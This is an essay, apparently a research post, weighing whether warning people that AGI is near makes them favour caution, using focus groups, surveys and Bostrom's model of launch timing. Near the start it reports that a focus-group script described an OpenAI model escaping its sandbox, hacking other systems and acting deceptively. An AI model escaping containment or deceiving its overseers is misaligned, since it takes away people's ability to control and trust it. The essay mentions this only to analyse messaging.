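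Engagious tested that approach in focus groups in the summer of 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe and regulation. The July version supported the warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August version replaced those citations with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. It had also changed other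 parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the account of the incident may not explain the whole effect.

If the incident did make the difference, citing the people with the most relevant expertise, as Herd advises, may persuade less than giving an example. His advice concerned when AGI will arrive, though, and company heads have commercial interests that independent experts lack. An older essay, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, urged safety advocates to prepare for frightening incidents because these could shift the public debate.

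Even if a message makes a danger feel close, it may not change what people want the government to do. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent several minutes writing a story, with help from an AI, about how a problem would affect their own lives. One experiment with 1,007 people concerned cuts to science funding, and another with 894 people concerned cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the problems feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites, enough to put the average writer above about 70 percent of the readers, but by only 0.16 for science funding. The second experiment measured policy support with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Herd's advice assumes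 that people ignore AGI because it feels remote, and these experiments show that making a problem feel closer can have quite different effects on policy support.

### Whether doubt about danger is doubt about timing

Herd's claim that people deny the danger because they think AGI is far off is easier to check, because researchers have asked sceptics for their reasons. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey, apparently from the same year, in which 31 percent of respondents disagreed with the statement and explained why in their own words. Of these, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, 23 percent said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 percent said AI was not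 yet a threat. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

These answers support Herd's claim that timing is a common reason for doubt, but not his stronger remark that it explains most arguments against AGI risk. They also show little of the pattern he describes. Only 1.5 percent of the sceptics said both that AI wouldn't cause extinction and that it wasn't a threat yet, which is about one in sixteen of those who denied extinction. This doesn't refute him, because he says the concern about timing emerges during a conversation, and it has little chance to emerge in a short written answer. Some of those who put other problems first also said that climate change or war was more immediate.

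Another 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, is harder for Herd to explain. Nine percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so for the next fifty. If most sceptics believed that AGI would be deadly but was a few decades off, the second figure should have been much higher. The other 78 percent may expect AGI even later, or they may not believe it would kill everyone.

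Some experts also doubt that AGI is near. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had contacted. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", a belief that correlated strongly with others in the survey. But the statement combines a prediction about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether to worry, so some correlation with other measures of worry is built in. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. This suggests that some people who think AGI is far away still care about the danger.

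Field also asked when people thought AGI should be built, and those who wanted it soon were less worried. These answers are preferences rather than forecasts, so they can't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more afraid of it.

Even a survey that measured both when people expect AGI and how much they fear it would not show whether one causes the other. Expecting AGI soon might make people afraid, as Herd thinks, but frightened people might also read more about AI and come to expect it sooner. The correlation could also be weak even if Herd were right, because many of those who expect AGI soonest are enthusiasts who work on it. A better test would be to persuade some people that AGI may be near, then ask them how dangerous it would be if someone built it. If Herd is right, their estimate of the danger should rise, even though nobody has given them any new reason to think AGI is dangerous.

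Field's survey included a rough test of persuasion. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and no passage had a significantly different effect from the others. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the study could have detected only a large difference. Some of the written objections were about forecasting itself. One reader complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another compared it to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. A message that opens with timing would present readers like these with the claim they find least credible first.

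It is also unclear whether the public has come to expect AGI sooner since Herd wrote. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 and 2025 in which the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed at around 60 percent. Those polls measured worry rather than expected dates, and worry could have stayed level while expectations changed, particularly if people came to see AI as more powerful but also more useful.

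Advocates may not have to say when the danger will arrive. Rethink Priorities suggests that they can convey urgency by explaining why preparations must begin well in advance, without arguing for short timelines. Engagious found that its participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

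## Whether concern for people alive today favours caution

Herd's advice assumes that people who care mainly about those alive today will want caution once they accept that AGI may be near. But they might want AGI sooner, because it could cure their illnesses or greatly lengthen their lives.

Herd comes close to admitting this in his reply to Seed. He says that acceleration will probably improve the world for a few years before disaster, and that this sets short-term concerns "directly against" long-term ones. If most people barely look twenty years ahead, as he claims, they should find those few good years tempting.

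MacAskill gave a similar warning in a 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He wrote that advocates who stress AI's importance may reach people who aren't longtermists and who notice how much aligned AI could do for them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss". If those people think the danger is small by comparison, they may become accelerationists, who want faster AI development. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

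MacAskill was describing people who think the danger is small. Bostrom has since worked out when someone might reasonably accept a large one.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, an approach known as a person-affecting view. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

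His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

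(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, launching it would raise life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century, one in ten, is still below that limit.

The 97 percent limit assumes that a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is about as good as 40 years for certain, and hardly anyone would agree. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, based on a curve from health economics where a lifespan's value grows as its length to the power of 0.74. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin toss. But with 40 and 1,400 years as fixed spans,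 the limit only falls from 97 to 93 percent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

### How long to wait

A launch could also come later, once safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a constant fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

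(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

or at once if the risk is already lower than that. Before that point, another year of safety work saves more expected years of life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. After it, the deaths cost more.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 percent. If it falls by nine-tenths each year, the wait is 1.7 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, launching immediately is best, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Long waits therefore make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

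Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a working AGI, and then to slow as they run out of tractable problems. When his model includes this pattern, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

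The model's constant death rate of 1/40 is a simplification that makes waiting look more harmful than it is. It implies that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year. The current rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. The rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, but at first the model overstates their deaths by a factor of about three. More realistic death rates would make the best waits longer.

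The average also hides a conflict between young and old. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 13 years for someone who can expect to live 60 more years, but only 15 months for someone who can expect to live 12 more years. The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives a starker example, in which a 55-year-old can choose between AGI now with a 50 percent risk of extinction and AGI in 70 years with a 1 percent risk. Someone who will be dead by then gains nothing from the safer launch, so may find the 50 percent risk attractive.

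The post describes this as a conflict between selfishness and altruism, but a commenter replied that it is more a conflict between longtermists and everyone else. The commenter has a point, because a completely unselfish person who considered only people alive today would also give up a lot of safety to avoid a 70-year delay. Herd's near-term message could therefore make younger listeners cautious and older ones impatient.

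### What impatience changes

Most people don't value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year, and discounting shrinks the prize that makes Bostrom's limits so high. The worked example below is not his, but it uses his death rates and formulas. With a yearly discount rate ρ, and with q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life before and after the launch, launching now beats never launching if the risk is below

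1 − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ).

The last column shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly discount rate | Life after launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Equally good | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% | Equally good | 44% | 11.3 years |
| 15% | Equally good | 14% | 16.6 years |
| 0% | Twice as good | 99% | 9.2 years |
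| 3% | Twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| 15% | Twice as good | 57% | 3.2 years |

The 15 percent discount rate represents Herd's "barely care". If AGI would only make life longer, discounting the future this heavily weakens the case for rushing. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 14 percent and the optimal delay grows by seven years, because the extra centuries of life count for almost nothing while an early death still counts in full.

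If AGI would also make life twice as good, impatience still lowers the highest risk someone would accept rather than never have AGI. But it shortens how long they would wait for it, because an impatient person dislikes putting off a better life. Bostrom points out this reversal himself.

Herd forecasts a few good years followed by disaster. Suppose acceleration doubled the quality of life for a time and then killed everyone. Someone who discounted the future at 15 percent a year would prefer that to an ordinary life if the good years lasted about four years. At 3 percent, the good years would have to last nearly 13. If people were as impatient as Herd says, and cared only about their own well-being, some of them could knowingly choose extinction.

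These results assume that life improves on the day of the launch. If the better and longer lives took ten years to arrive, the 57 percent limit would fall to 19 percent. If a listener with a discount rate of 15 percent expected life after the launch to be a fifth worse than now, perhaps because AI would take their job, they would refuse even a risk-free launch. So an impatient listener's reaction to the news that AGI is near depends heavily on what they expect from its first few years. Campaigners who talk about lost jobs as well as extinction may therefore be making caution more attractive.

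### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom had already considered one part of Kulveit's objection, that people want their children to be happy. He thinks such concerns might roughly cancel out, because a grandparent may accept a delay for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want AGI sooner for the sake of a dying parent. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because it favours only caution. Bostrom leaves that wish out of his model, although he acknowledges in a footnote that people may have it.

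The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader attack in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract, so a careful reader will know about it, but Häggström worries about policymakers who take the conclusions literally.

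Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want even for themselves. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to react with disbelief rather than accept a 95 percent risk, or even 1 percent. He cites no survey for this. If he is right, the risk aversion in Bostrom's model is much too mild, because someone who wouldn't risk even 1 percent must see almost no value in the extra centuries.

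Bostrom considers a view of this kind, which he calls the "full cup", on which living to about seventy matters a great deal and living much longer adds little. He accepts that it would justify much longer waits, but rejects it because people may be judging extra years by the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. Herd, however, found that younger people questioned how much longer they would want to live even when he offered them healthier lives. The promise of 1,400 years does little to offset such listeners' fear of dying soon.

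Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence. This demand concerns who should decide, so it would stand even if Bostrom had calculated people's interests correctly. Requiring a majority doesn't guarantee caution, since most people might vote to go ahead.

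People could also live longer without superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that controllable AI systems, or "tool AI", could transform medicine and deliver most of what people want from AI. If beneficial AGI takes another couple of decades, he thinks it will be worth the wait. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to delay launching superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and he doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

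Some possible outcomes are also worse than death. *Possible Divergence* notes that even a selfish person might refuse the gamble if AGI could bring immense suffering, although some might believe they could escape it by suicide. Bostrom's basic model has no outcome worse than death, and adding one would lower every limit in the table.

### Whether present lives justify spending on prevention

Caution can also take the form of safety research, which governments and donors can fund without delaying AI. Alexander argued that funding it makes sense even for people who ignore future generations. With about 7 billion lives at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average. He estimated that saving as many through the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would cost $30 million, or about $4,300 a life. Spending $30 million on prevention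 would therefore save more lives than giving it to those charities if it cut the risk by more than one in a million. He thought the reduction would probably be much larger, though he admitted that nobody can calculate such small numbers reliably.

Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists would disagree with people who count only those alive today. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1 percent chance of killing all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present people would have no preference. A longtermist would much rather prevent the war. Alexander doubted that donors often face such choices.

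His calculation gives the value of reducing the risk but leaves out the cost. Suppose that $3 billion of research would cut a 10 percent risk of extinction to 9.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, at $375 each, far less than the charities spend to save a life. If the same money cut the risk only to 9.999 percent, each life would cost $37,500, and the charities would do more good. There is very little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth for AI. Each additional dollar probably also achieves less, because donors fund the best projects first. This uncertainty matters little to a longtermist, who also counts the many future lives that extinction would prevent. Someone who counts only present lives has good reason to support some safety research but may not think it the best use of the next dollar.

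Governments will generally spend more to save a life than the best charities will. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 340 of the about 340 million Americans. That is worth $3.4 billion, more than a hundred times Alexander's $30 million. A safety project could therefore do less good per dollar than malaria nets and still be an excellent use of public money, even counting only Americans alive today. MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do "far, far better" on global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

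The case for delay is weaker than the case for research. About 170,000 people die every day, so the 8,000 or so lives that a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would save today equal little more than an hour of ordinary deaths. If superintelligence would end those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost during that year. Delay might well do that while the danger is high, but a listener has to believe that the extra time would make AGI safer. Research that doesn't slow development has no such deaths to offset.

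### Herd's prediction about risk-taking

In October 2024, two months after his essay, Herd used the same premise to predict that people would take large risks. Tegmark had argued in *The Hopium Wars* that developers should have to give quantitative safety guarantees before AGI is approved, much as nuclear reactors must have a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent a year. In the comments, Noosphere89 suggested that a good safety case might bring the chance of AI killing everyone down to 0.1 percent. Herd hoped for that too, but wrote that "we'll probably take much larger risks than that", because people are impulsive, cognitively limited and "typically neither utilitarian nor longtermist".

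He wasn't recommending this. In the same discussion he wrote that a sane world would ban launching autonomous, self-teaching AGI until researchers had carefully analysed the alignment methods and tested them in closed environments.

Herd's essay gave people's lack of longtermism as a reason to warn them about near-term danger, but here he expected it to make them accept risk. Both can be true, because a warning may make people more cautious and still leave them willing to take far more risk than a longtermist would. Even the lowest limit in the table above, 14 percent, is 140 times the 0.1 percent Herd hoped for.

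Herd also expected the decision to deploy a dangerous system to be settled by an argument inside a company, "probably between the lab head and some concerned engineers". In that case, a more cautious public would affect the decision only if laws or outside pressure limited what the company could do.
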